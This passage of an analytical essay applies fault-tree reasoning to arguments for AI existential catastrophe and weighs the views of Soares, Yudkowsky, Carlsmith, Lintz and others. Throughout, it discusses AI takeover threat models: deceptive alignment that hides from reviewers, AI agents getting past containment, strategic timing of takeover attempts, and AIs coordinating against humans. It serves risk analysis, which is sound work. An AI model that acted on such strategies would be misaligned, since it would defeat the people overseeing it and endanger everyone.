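According to the argument, each of these factors approaches 1 as the system becomes more capable. If a system defeats each of the three barriers with probability 0.3, the product is about 0.03. At 0.9 it is 0.73, and at 0.99 it is 0.97.

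Strictly speaking, {E} is a minimal cut set only if the product is exactly 1. The difference hardly matters at 0.97, but at 0.03, calling E sufficient would overstate the danger more than thirtyfold. The claim that one event is enough therefore applies only to very capable systems, not to weak ones with equally bad goals.

The formula also shows that adding barriers helps much more against the weaker system. Going from three barriers to ten would reduce the probability from about 3% to less than one in 100,000. Against a system that defeats each barrier with probability 0.99, the same seven extra barriers would reduce it only from 97% to 90%. The same effect made deceptive alignment a first-order set when the bowtie's barriers all failed together.

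The reliability engineer at MIRI reaches a similar conclusion about a hostile superintelligence, and mostly doubts that anyone could limit the damage once it exists. The engineer thinks restricting a young AI's contact with the world would be wise but would probably not reduce the risk by several factors of ten. The remaining option is prevention. Developers could learn enough about how artificial minds work to predict and change their motives, or they could wait to build a superintelligence until they can do so safely. The engineer very roughly estimates that an international ban would reduce the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and massive investment in alignment research by another factor of ten.

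Both options prevent E itself, as a first-order event requires. Bostrom makes a related point in the publisher's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014). He warns that our fate could come to depend on a superintelligence as the fate of gorillas now depends on us, but notes that humans have the advantage of moving first.

### Is this one event?

People most often describe the single event as an AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But this doesn't qualify as a basic event, because an AI that can dominate the world has already got past every barrier.

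Other descriptions do better, though each has a cost.

| Proposed single event | Does it assume that later barriers fail? | Is it enough for catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI gains a decisive strategic advantage | Yes | Nearly by definition |
| Someone runs a misaligned AI that nobody can stop | Yes | By definition |
| Someone runs a misaligned AI | No | No, because many misaligned systems would be too weak |
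| Someone runs a misaligned AI that is sufficiently capable | Only if "sufficiently" means "enough to defeat every barrier" | Depends on the level of capability |

The last description is the most defensible, provided that it defines the level of capability without mentioning the barriers, as in "better than the best human teams at every kind of scientific and engineering work". Whether such a system would defeat all the barriers is then a factual question. If it would, the event is first-order; otherwise, other things have to go wrong as well.

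Even this description combines more than one condition. "Misaligned" means alignment training failed, and "runs" means no review stopped the system's use. Let K be the event that someone runs a system of the stated capability, whatever its goals. E is then K AND A, where A is still the failure of alignment training, so the set has order two. Once companies routinely run systems that powerful, K will be a present condition, like the computer that was already in use, and A will be the only failure still needed.

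K does not seem to hold yet. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents got past containment, but people found out and stopped them, so both K and A are still needed for this route. K is unusual because AI companies are trying to bring it about, so the need for K gives little protection unless somebody deliberately holds it back.

A review before the system runs could be another barrier. If the review would detect misalignment even in a system trying to hide it, its failure is a third member of the set and a second failure after K. If the system can deceive the reviewers, their failure is another effect of E and doesn't count separately. The order of the route may depend on whether developers can detect misalignment in a system that is better at hiding it than they are at finding it.

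### How capable would the system have to be?

In his discussion of the first critical try, Yudkowsky offers several possible thresholds. He thinks a system would be dangerous if it could design molecular machines and pay someone to assemble them, build a more intelligent system on computers it had broken into, or manipulate the people it communicates with as easily as people manipulate machines. Because these are abilities of the system, we can describe them without assuming that a particular barrier has already failed. It is much harder to say how much of each ability would be enough.

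The argument works only if the system can outperform all the defences against it combined, not just the average person. It must hide its misalignment from the best available tests, including any run by other AIs. It must also act without being recognised in time, and keep running when people try to cut its power or isolate it. A system as good as the world's best hacker could probably escape from a badly secured computer, but it might need months to acquire weapons, money or accomplices, and people could notice it during that time.

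The gap also depends on when the system acts. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, a system that could take over in one year might fail a few years later, once defenders had better software and more capable AIs of their own. A fixed score on a capability test therefore cannot show whether a system is capable enough to take over.

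Extinction might require less than domination. Another version of the EA Forum entry notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since it may require being safe from existing and future attacks. An AI that killed everyone and then stopped working because nobody was maintaining its power supply would never have dominated the world, but the result would still be a catastrophe. A less powerful system could cause this outcome, but only if it did not try to preserve itself. Most versions of the argument assume that the system needs to survive to achieve its goals, which gives it a reason to keep people alive until it can replace them.

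### Would the system win?

In July 2022 Soares, posting as So8res, published *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, a list of things that must go right for humanity to survive. A commenter called titotal objected that Soares was assuming, without saying so, a nearly 100% probability that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. titotal also complained that Soares was treating misalignment and extinction as the same thing, when an AI might do things people don't want without killing them all.

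Bensinger replied a week later, arguing that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution did not select people for their ability to do science, which emerged as a side effect of other abilities. The average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, surpassed about 2,500 years of human thinking about the game after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger also guessed that existing computers were already powerful enough to run a general AI. He asked whether titotal disputed these points, or disputed that they were enough to predict that at least one early system could defeat humanity if alignment failed.

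The reply answers the charge that no argument supported the premise, though the argument it gives has a gap. Bensinger's points support the claim that AI will reason much better than people, but they do not show that better reasoning would defeat people who start with all the factories, armies and power stations. In Go, both players have the same resources, the rules never change, and a program can practise millions of times without consequences. None of these conditions would hold for a system trying to take over the world. Bensinger himself called the Go result a strong hint, not a proof, that human scientific reasoning is similarly weak.

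In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a moderately good connection to the outside world could become independent of human infrastructure. In his example, a system designs molecular machinery and persuades someone to assemble the first stage without knowing its purpose. If that is possible, the system would not need an army or a factory at the start.

Much depends on how far intelligence can replace experiments. If a system could design a decisive technology almost entirely by reasoning, people would have few chances to detect it. If it needed a long series of laboratory tests, it would have to get equipment, helpers and time, and keep the work hidden throughout. Detection would then have a real chance of stopping it, so this route to catastrophe would require at least one more event, the failure of detection. Nobody knows which is true for a system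 much more capable than any person, so the near-certainty that titotal objected to needs more support than Bensinger's reply gives it.

The reply is also about "at least one early system", where "early" means within five years of when people first start building an AI that could do all the work of human engineers in at least one hard science. This is weaker than a claim about the first such system, because the dangerous one could appear in the fourth or fifth year, after people have had several years to study and use its predecessors.

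### Would people see it coming?

The four-step argument describes the system when it is already powerful. An objection in the comments under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* concerns the period before that. The objection is that a single AI becomes much more intelligent than its rivals only after it has grown rapidly, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control the early growth.

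A reply in the same discussion is that no superintelligence is needed to explain how people could miss the growth. Developers do not know what a model will be able to do before they train it, and may not find out during training or for some time afterwards. But in this version people miss the growth through their own ignorance, not because the AI defeated them. Missing it is then a separate failure with its own probability, and belongs in the cut set next to the failure of alignment training.

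The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar point in response to Yudkowsky. He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures. If capabilities grow gradually, systems will misbehave while they are still weak enough for people to correct them. Developers can also use these weaker systems for alignment research. The first critical try would then fail only if people had also wasted these earlier opportunities.

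Yudkowsky answers that many of the problems will appear only in systems that are already dangerous. If the tendency to look aligned in order to deceive developers emerges about midway through the sequence, around half of the problems will first appear after it, in systems that may already be hiding others. Developers can try to provoke dangerous behaviour early, in a laboratory, but they would need to predict which problems will come later, and their laboratory solutions would also have to work on systems that are actually dangerous.

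An AI might also reveal itself by acting too soon. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 95% chance next year, but there is only an 8% chance that its developers will still be running it by then. Waiting gives it a 7.6% chance of success, so its odds are better if it tries now. The discussion in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a case like this and accepts that a failed attempt could serve as a warning. It adds that an AI with a 95% chance of success would still be in a significantly new situation, which the earlier attempt would not have tested. Such warnings are also dangerous, because five independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 41% chance of at least one success.

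How much difference a gradual transition makes is a matter of judgement. In a discussion of *The Problem*, MIRI's argument for halting AI development, one commenter considers a world in which people have three years to work with AIs of nearly human ability before any is obviously superintelligent. The commenter writes that this makes takeover much harder to analyse and, in the end, about three times less likely. If the starting probability were 90%, that would leave 30%, so a gradual transition could greatly reduce the risk without making the route safe.

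Gradual growth does not rule out a decisive lead either. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about this possibility in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. The same lead in months gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles every year, a developer six months ahead of its nearest rival has an AI about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the developer's AI is 64 times as capable.

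### Could other AIs stop it?

A misaligned system might have to compete with many other AIs, not just the unaided humans considered so far. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future in which one AI dominates with a relatively stable one in which many AIs compete and cooperate. The AIs in the second future might work for rival companies, governments, newspapers and armies. Most of their owners would have something to lose from a takeover, and an AI that tried one would face opponents of roughly its own ability, even if it were far more capable than any human.

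Whether having several AIs protects people depends on how easily one AI can stop another. Suppose five developers each run an equally capable AI with a 30% chance of being misaligned. If any aligned AI could defeat the misaligned ones, a catastrophe would require all five to be misaligned. If attack were so much easier than defence that nobody could block it, one misaligned AI would be enough. The calculation also depends on whether the AIs might all be misaligned for the same reason, such as a flaw in a training method that every developer uses.

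| What a catastrophe requires | Probability if misalignment is independent | Probability if there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw misaligns all five |
|---|---|---|
| All five AIs are misaligned | 0.2% | 10% |
| At least one AI is misaligned | 83% | 74% |

In the last column, each AI still has an overall 30% chance of being misaligned. Having several AIs is very good protection if defence is easy and their faults are unrelated, but the shared flaw removes most of that benefit. If attack is easy, adding more AIs makes a catastrophe more likely, because any of them could cause it.

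Real conflicts would probably fall between these extremes. Defenders could use aligned AIs to find security flaws, watch for suspicious activity and prepare for an attack. But they would have to obey laws and wait for human approval, while a rogue system would not. Developers might also have made the aligned AIs less capable in order to make them safe. So an aligned AI could lose to a rogue one even if the two were equally capable on paper.

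Even if no AI could take over alone, several might do it together. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot rely on setting AIs against each other once they can coordinate by reasoning about one another's code. Two systems with different goals might each gain more by dividing the world's resources than by fighting on behalf of their owners. AIs that didn't care about human survival would have no reason to defend people for their own sake.

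Others doubt that a balance between AIs would last long enough for this to matter. They argue that if each system can improve itself, the fastest will soon overtake the rest and have little to gain from cooperating with them. This prediction differs from that of the other reply, which depends on AIs making agreements and keeping them.

Coordination would also require more events. Every AI strong enough to resist would have to be willing to sacrifice humans, and the AIs would have to agree on a plan without people or an aligned AI discovering it in time. A shared training method could make them all misaligned at once, but it would not by itself get them to agree on a plan.

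## If many things must go right, is each single failure fatal?

A second argument for first-order catastrophe, which does not depend on one overpowering system, is that humanity survives only if many things go right at once, so failing at any of them could be fatal. Soares makes this argument in a 2022 post published as So8res. People had told him that his pessimism seemed to need a long chain of mishaps to hit a narrow target. He answers that survival is the narrow target, and puts the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He had made a similar argument about Carlsmith's model in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he agrees that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is at least 5% but calls that number much too low.

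His requirements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind. They fall into three groups, with two examples of each here:

- The state of the world. There must be some way of using an early AGI that would prevent the world's destruction, and no government may stop a group from saving the world with it.
- Technical alignment. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They must also do much of the work without an AGI to study, unless the world can put off deploying a misaligned one for long enough.
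- Conduct inside the leading organisations. The bureaucracy must be able to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, probably under immense pressure, and the team must not leak its technology.

The full list has about fifteen items. Soares leaves out misuse because he expects people who had managed everything on the list to behave fairly reasonably. He also thinks humanity might avoid the problem, for instance by emulating human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI, but he is pessimistic about that too.

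### From survival to ruin

Let W, T and O be the events that the state of the world, the technical work and the organisations are all good enough. Soares's model is then:

Survival = W AND T AND O

Ruin = (not W) OR (not T) OR (not O)

The second line follows from the first by the same swap of gates that turns cut sets into path sets. Ruin has three minimal cut sets, each containing one failure. Its only minimal path set contains all three failures, so preventing ruin requires preventing all three.

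If survival depends on three independent requirements and each has a 50% chance of holding, the probability of survival is 12.5%. With more requirements, survival can be just as unlikely even if each one is more likely to hold. For example, an 86% chance of meeting each of fifteen independent requirements gives a survival probability of about 10%, close to Soares's estimate.

However, the length of a list proves little by itself. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to Soares, points out that people can break any event down into as many ANDs and ORs as they like. Ten requirements with a 99% chance each would still give about a 90% chance of survival. Soares gives no probabilities for his individual requirements, and the reply treats some of them as nearly certain. It gives a chance of over 95% that a suitable way to use an early AGI exists, if the other requirements hold. It also says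 that another requirement, that alignment researchers work as part of AGI development, seems to have basically been met already.

### Requirements with a common cause

Soares had warned against the multiple-stage fallacy, in which multiplying the probabilities of many stages gives a misleadingly low result. He considers whether his own list makes survival look too unlikely in the same way. He accepts that the requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so survival is more probable than the product of the separate chances.

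The table shows how much this could matter for three requirements with a 50% chance each.

| How the requirements are related | Survival | Ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Humanity has a 50% chance of being competent. If it is, it meets each requirement with probability 0.9, and if not, with probability 0.1 | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Perfectly correlated | 50% | 50% |

The order is one in every row because a single unmet requirement still leads to ruin. The correlation only makes failures more likely to happen together, which leaves more cases with no failure.

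Correlation from a common cause makes a list of requirements less alarming, even though it makes a set of safeguards less reassuring, as it did in the bowtie.

Soares concludes that survival is at least as likely as his being wrong about humanity's future competence, however many problems he lists. He thinks the chance that he is wrong is small, and his main evidence is the response to COVID-19. By his account, the US federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He therefore doubts that a smaller AI disaster would lead to a sensible response. He also suspects that technical people see that technical work is in a bad state but imagine that policy is in good hands, while policy people imagine the reverse.

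The pandemic is mixed evidence. The United States also authorised its first vaccines within a year of the outbreak, so its competence varied a lot between tasks. This weakens the forecast of general incompetence. But it also suggests that the requirements are less correlated than Soares thinks, and if all of them are necessary, weaker correlation makes survival less likely.

### Requirements that can replace each other

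Soares also concedes that some of his requirements trade off against each other. A sufficiently good technical solution might remove the need for well-run teams or global coordination. If so, poor coordination is fatal only when such a solution is also missing, and both failures belong in the same cut set.

Some items on Soares's list contain an "or". One requires that researchers can build on each other's work, that the problems don't need many steps in sequence, or that the teams have a lot of time. This requirement fails only if all three alternatives fail, so its cut set has order three. Another requires that a leading organisation has enough time to finish. Soares thinks this very likely means that either no other organisation can build AGI for several years, or all those that can are cautious and friendly, in which case two things have to go wrong for the requirement to fail.

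Alex Lintz developed the idea of substitutes further after a conversation with Soares. His *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022) names technical alignment, safety-conscious deployment decisions, and coordination between the organisations that could deploy AGI. He suggests imagining that survival requires 100 points, which could be split almost equally among the three pillars or divided 90, 5 and 5.

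Lintz describes three levels for each pillar: strong success on one largely removes the need for success on the others, partial success must be combined with partial success elsewhere, and failure means another pillar needs strong success. In one of his scenarios, researchers find a complete solution to alignment and send it to every lab, and even badly led companies in fierce competition use it. In another, the United States and China have neither a solution nor an agreement, but both are so careful that neither deploys an AGI for fifty years.

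In this model, catastrophe requires one pillar to fail while neither of the other two reaches strong success. This can happen through three combinations, each made up of three events. Suppose, for illustration, that each pillar independently has a 10% chance of strong success, a 40% chance of partial success and a 50% chance of failure. The probability of survival is 33.5%. If strong success could not make up for a failure elsewhere, it would be 12.5%, as in Soares's simple model.

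Whether catastrophe really requires three failures depends on what is possible in practice. Lintz understands the MIRI view to be that all three pillars are very hard to achieve in practice, though not terribly hard in principle. For someone who thinks strong success is out of reach, failure on any one pillar is enough. Lintz also thinks that survival generally requires at least a little progress on every pillar, because even a cheap and simple alignment method is useless if the leading developers refuse to adopt it.

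Not everyone agrees that a technical solution could make up for poor coordination. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori argues that a plan for superintelligence must avoid three outcomes: all-out war between nuclear superpowers, extinction by misaligned AI, and a permanent dictatorship by whoever controls the superintelligence. Solving alignment would not stop a country that was losing the race from starting a war, and it might give a dictator an obedient superintelligence. Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, thinks that international coordination to slow or stop development and mass awareness of the risks are both necessary.

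Amadori's conclusion rests partly on a broader idea of disaster. A nuclear war need not kill everyone, and a dictatorship would leave at least one human in control. Even so, his argument exposes a gap in Soares's model, which leaves out misuse. He also sees a different common cause, blaming much of the danger in all three cases on competitive pressure to cut corners rather than on general incompetence. If he is right, removing that pressure would make all three outcomes less likely.

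### Many routes and short routes

The word "disjunctive" can mean that there are many routes to catastrophe or that each route is short. Either claim can be true without the other, but Soares's simple model implies both, because each unmet requirement is a separate route with one step.

Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each requiring three independent failures, and each failure has a probability of 0.1. No single failure is enough, and the total probability of catastrophe is about 1%. If there is instead only one route, and it requires one failure with a probability of 0.1, the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Only the second case has a first-order cut set, which is the fault-tree term for a single failure that is enough to cause the catastrophe.

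*AI doom is not only disjunctive* describes many possible routes to doom, each requiring several steps. For any one AGI project to cause doom directly, the system must have the kind of goals that would give it a reason to take over if misaligned, its developers must fail to align it, it must get access to resources in the outside world, and it must be powerful enough to succeed. The paper's rough probabilities for the first project are 0.35, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold, which multiply to about 5%. Much more pessimistic values of 0.65, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.95 give about 45%.

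Yet the writer's overall estimate of doom is about 25%, because there will probably be many projects and every one of them has to avoid catastrophe. Six independent projects, each with the same 5.25% risk, would bring the total to about 28%. The real calculation would be more complicated, because the writer expects the risk per project to fall as developers improve and the outcomes to be highly correlated. On this view, reducing the number of groups that can build AGI would lower the overall risk, even though several things must go wrong for any one project to cause a catastrophe.

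### Five kinds of extinction

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events involving AI in which all or almost all humans are killed. This scope is narrower than catastrophe as defined here, since it excludes a loss of control that leaves people alive. The paper also excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates.

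Critch and Tsimerman's classification is based on whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who did. An intention to kill only some people also counts if nearly everyone dies as a result. They describe five kinds and illustrate each with a scenario.

| Who intended to kill | What goes wrong in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over most of the economy and politics, solar panels replace farms, and most of the remaining people starve |
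| States | Militaries let AI command their drones, leaders program them to retaliate automatically, the drones overreact, and leaders fear that backing down would look weak |
| Institutions | Lawmakers fail to regulate robotics companies, fighting breaks out between companies and governments, one company secretly makes a bioweapon, and its attempt to bargain after releasing it fails |
| Individuals | Groups that want to kill everyone rehearse in simulated worlds, and nobody stops the real attack |
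| An AI | A social media AI develops a desire to survive, gets an employee to steal an AGI for it, and the two AIs win a war with human help before exterminating the survivors |

Every case belongs to at least one of the five kinds, so humanity must prevent all five to survive. Critch and Tsimerman call this a tautology. In a fault tree, the five kinds would be the inputs to an OR gate directly below the top event. But "a state kills everyone" is a more specific version of the top event, not a basic event. How many failures it requires depends on the part of the tree beneath it, which a classification by intention does not include.

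All five scenarios involve more than one failure. In the scenario about individuals, rehearsal lets the attackers fix problems in a plan that would normally have many points of failure. Each step becomes more likely to succeed, but the attack still works only if the defenders fail to stop it, so rehearsal doesn't reduce the number of failures required. But the scenarios can't show that extinction always requires several failures. Critch and Tsimerman wrote them to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, not to find the fewest steps that would suffice, and some of the steps may be unnecessary.

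### Which requirements would be fatal alone?

To test whether missing a requirement is a first-order failure, suppose that it is missed but everything else on Soares's list goes right. If humanity could still survive, that failure isn't enough to cause catastrophe on its own. The table applies this test to the six examples.

| What fails | What could still prevent catastrophe | Fatal alone? |
|---|---|---|
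| No way of using an early AGI would prevent the world's destruction | Every organisation that could build a dangerous AGI refuses to deploy it | Only if they cannot hold out |
| A government stops a group from saving the world | Nothing, if nobody else can save it | Yes, but by definition |
| Researchers miss a lethal problem | Someone notices warning signs before the system is too powerful to stop | Yes, if the problem stays hidden and the system can defeat every barrier |
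| Researchers cannot do enough work without an AGI to study | The world delays deployment until they finish | No |
| The bureaucracy cannot recognise fake solutions | The team has a real solution and happens to use it | No |
| The team leaks its technology | Nobody who obtains it deploys a misaligned AGI | No |

Soares requires that no government act in ways that "prevent a (private or public) group from saving the world with AGI". This breaks the rule for basic events because it describes the failure by its result. A more neutral event, such as a government shutting down the leading project, might be harmless or even helpful if the project was about to deploy a misaligned system. "Enough time" has a similar defect, because having too little time already means that the work was unfinished.

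The missed problem is the strongest candidate for a single fatal failure, although calling it "lethal" also assumes part of the answer. It means that alignment training has failed in a system capable enough to defeat the remaining safeguards. This is again the route through a single misaligned system, and it depends on the premise that an early rogue AI would win, which titotal accused Soares of leaving unstated.

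Most of the other failures lead to catastrophe by making it more likely that someone runs a misaligned AI capable of taking over, or by making this harder to catch. A leak gives less careful developers a chance to build AGI and shortens the leading team's head start. Soares gives the example of a team that might have three years to work out alignment instead of six months. A bureaucracy that accepts a fake solution may deploy a misaligned system without knowing it. In a fault tree, such failures would mostly sit below the event of running a misaligned AI, rather than beside it as separate routes to catastrophe.

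Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that several of Soares's scenarios assume alignment is hard, which makes the argument "less disjunctive than it might seem". Byrnes shares that assumption, because he expects future AI to learn mainly through rewards rather than by imitating human writing, and thinks nobody yet knows how to give such a system good motives. He also describes the opposite view, in which today's fairly well-behaved models keep getting smarter and a developer can make one care about a user's long-term interests by writing that in its instructions. If alignment were that easy, a hurried team or a leak would be much less likely to produce a misaligned system, and many of the failures on Soares's list would be survivable.

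## Does every route to catastrophe need several separate failures?

Optimists answer that several things would have to go wrong, and that each gives people another chance to prevent catastrophe. The best-known probability estimates for such a route come from Joseph Carlsmith, who is himself worried about AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument for catastrophe into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

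### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand fairly accurately what they could gain from having power over people. All six premises concern the period up to 2070.

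| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
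| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for each premise. He had never claimed much precision, and his low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

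Premises 3 and 5 lower the overall probability the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thinks ordinary testing would reveal many problems before deployment, and that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system could pretend to be aligned, but it would have to care about being deployed and fool people who were watching for deception. On premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of disempowering everyone. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

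He also expects people to react to a serious incident. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree to ban certain systems, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. These reactions could fail if capabilities rose too quickly, if safe systems were more expensive or less useful than risky ones, or if misaligned systems behaved well until long after deployment.

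### How many of the premises are failures?

Only premises 4 and 5 of Carlsmith's six describe something going wrong, so the six premises do not imply a minimal cut set of order six. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument in slightly different claims, grouping some as preconditions and others as existential consequences. The original six can be sorted in a similar way. Premises 1 and 2 are conditions, and premise 3 is a fact about how difficult a technical problem is. Premise 6 is a value judgement, and anyone who already counts the permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe can drop it.

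The conditions look much closer to being met than they did in 2021. RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes governments rapidly adopting AI for everything from administration to national defence, with autonomous agents in early deployment. This supports premise 2, because it would be hard to explain if the incentives to use such systems were weak.

Premise 1 is more debatable. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it, warning that AI systems often perform less reliably in real conditions than in tests. The framework also describes current AI as uneven, with strong results on some tasks and significant failures on others. That unevenness alone does not count against premise 1, which requires superiority only at some powerful tasks.

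Here is what happens to Carlsmith's original numbers as a reader takes more of the premises as given.

| Taken as given | Premises still needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5.1% |
| APS systems are feasible (1) | 5 | 7.9% |
| Also, there are strong incentives to build them (2) | 4 | 9.9% |
| Also, permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe (6) | 3 | 10.4% |
| Also, aligned systems are much harder to build (3) | 2 | 26% |

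Accepting the two conditions roughly doubles the probability. Someone who accepts premise 2 but gives premise 1 only a 90% probability gets 8.9%. Dropping premise 6 lowers the order by one but hardly changes the probability, because Carlsmith was nearly certain that premise was true.

The last row is the most doubtful, since nobody has settled how hard alignment will be. The 40% for premise 3 may also need to change if APS systems arrive early. Carlsmith chose that figure partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress, and researchers may get less than ten. But they now have fairly capable models to study, which he did not have in 2021.

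Even the count of two failures is unreliable. Like "takeover" in Growiec and Prettner's tree, premise 5 already implies that other barriers failed, so an analyst should break it down further. Carlsmith lists many things a power-seeking system might need, including secrecy, computing power, money, human labour and control of automated factories, and says that going from seeking power to getting it is far from trivial. Each of these needs could give defenders an opportunity to intervene. Premise 4 also combines several failures, because it requires developers to deploy a misaligned system and then respond inadequately to any early warnings.

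An appendix to Carlsmith's work shows how much the number of steps depends on how the argument is divided. It compresses the argument into three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build (35%), and misaligned ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, almost the same as in the six-premise version.

### Is it a mistake to multiply the stages?

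Carlsmith's estimate multiplies the probabilities of six stages, which may make catastrophe look too unlikely. Soares warned against this kind of mistake, which Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith describes three ways it could apply to his own estimate.

One is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have happened. By the time someone considers premise 5, they should be picturing a world in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and attempts to prevent this have failed. If they picture today's world instead, their estimate will be too low. In the extreme case, a person might estimate the chance that each premise and all the earlier ones are true (the last column of the first table) and then multiply those figures. That would give about 0.003%, nearly 2,000 times lower than the correct product, because it counts the doubt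 about premise 1 six times.

The number of stages can also bias the result. Many people are reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely. Six stages at 90% each multiply to 53%, and twelve multiply to 28%, so these people could nearly halve their estimate of the risk by splitting the same scenario into more stages.

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false. For example, Carlsmith notes that somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or that a system that falls short of his definition might still seek power. He therefore calls the product a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. Misuse and other kinds of misalignment would add more. In a fault tree, each of these is another branch under an OR gate. Carlsmith's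 examples also show that the six premises are not strictly a minimal cut set, because the catastrophe can happen without some of them.

Multiplying has a good defence, however. Some events need many things to happen, and a person who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook this. Carlsmith points out that using very few premises can hide requirements, just as using many can exaggerate them. Showing that one method is biased doesn't show that another is better. Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened and the analyst adds the probabilities of other routes separately.

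The objection therefore applies more strongly to some optimistic arguments than to others. Carlsmith conditions each premise on the ones before it, warns that his argument leaves out some routes to catastrophe, and checks the result against a shorter version. An argument that lists ten safeguards, gives each a 10% chance of failing, and multiplies those chances as if the failures were independent does none of this.

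### Wanting to take over and being able to

The bullseye argument is a different argument for a higher order. Pessimists often say that developers have to hit a small target, because only a few of the possible AI systems have goals compatible with human survival. But most possible systems would also be unable to defeat humanity, so dangerous systems are a small target too. Extinction requires a system that both has goals incompatible with human survival and is able to defeat humanity.

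| | Cannot defeat humanity | Can defeat humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Does not want to | A flawed tool, which may still do harm | A powerful helper |
| Wants to | A failed attempt, which serves as a warning | Extinction or enslavement |

On this view, the outcome depends on whether AI becomes safe before it becomes able to conquer the world. If it does, humanity survives. If AI becomes dangerous while still weak, its failed attempts at conquest lead to better monitoring, stricter laws and more safety research, which make the next attempt harder.

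The argument rests mainly on the claim that the ability to take over is rare. All complex software has bugs, and all people have blind spots. Development tends to remove the flaws that affect a system's ordinary work, but it may leave others. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in absurd conspiracies, and this did not make him worse at chess. Similarly, an AI could be brilliant at its job but hopeless at fighting a war against humanity, which it would never have practiced.

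Specialisation might also make takeover harder. The best triathlete in the world would lose a relay to a team of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner. If AI works the same way, a general system with plans of its own would face a narrower system that beats it in each field.

The most obvious reply to the bullseye argument is that companies want AI that is good at strategy, cybersecurity, engineering, persuasion and running large organisations, which are most of the skills a takeover would require. The ability to take over may therefore be common among profitable AI systems, even if it is rare among all possible ones. Showing that one particular system would fail also isn't enough, because people will go on to build a more capable one. Defenders of the argument answer that earlier failures change what happens later. The dispute then depends on whether defences improve faster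 than capabilities, which the bullseye argument does not establish.

The argument also depends on warnings appearing before any system is strong enough to succeed. If weak systems hide their goals and wait, there might be almost no cases in the table's warning box by then.

The number of AI systems also matters. Suppose every AI wants to take over, and each independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to. With a million systems, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%, but with a billion it is 63%. Copies of the same model would not be independent, so the second figure is too high for a billion copies of a few models. Still, the need for two unlikely conditions in one system is reassuring only if there are not too many systems.

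The Nintil blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* divides the standard case for AI risk into the claims that people will build very advanced AI, that it will be misaligned, and that it will win. It notes that writers on AI safety have said much less about the third claim than about the other two. Many of them have relied on advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or superhuman manipulation to explain how AI would win. The essay assumes that none of these is possible and concludes that an AI with fast reactions, perfect memory and better strategic planning than any human would still pose plenty of danger. So the second target may be larger than the bullseye argument suggests.

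But Nintil also argues that the odds of an AI victory depend on how vulnerable the world is. A data centre sent back to seventeenth-century London could do very little, because it would have no networks to break into and no way to rent computers anonymously. The modern world offers both, but people could make it less vulnerable. The essay suggests that doing so might be easier than achieving alignment.

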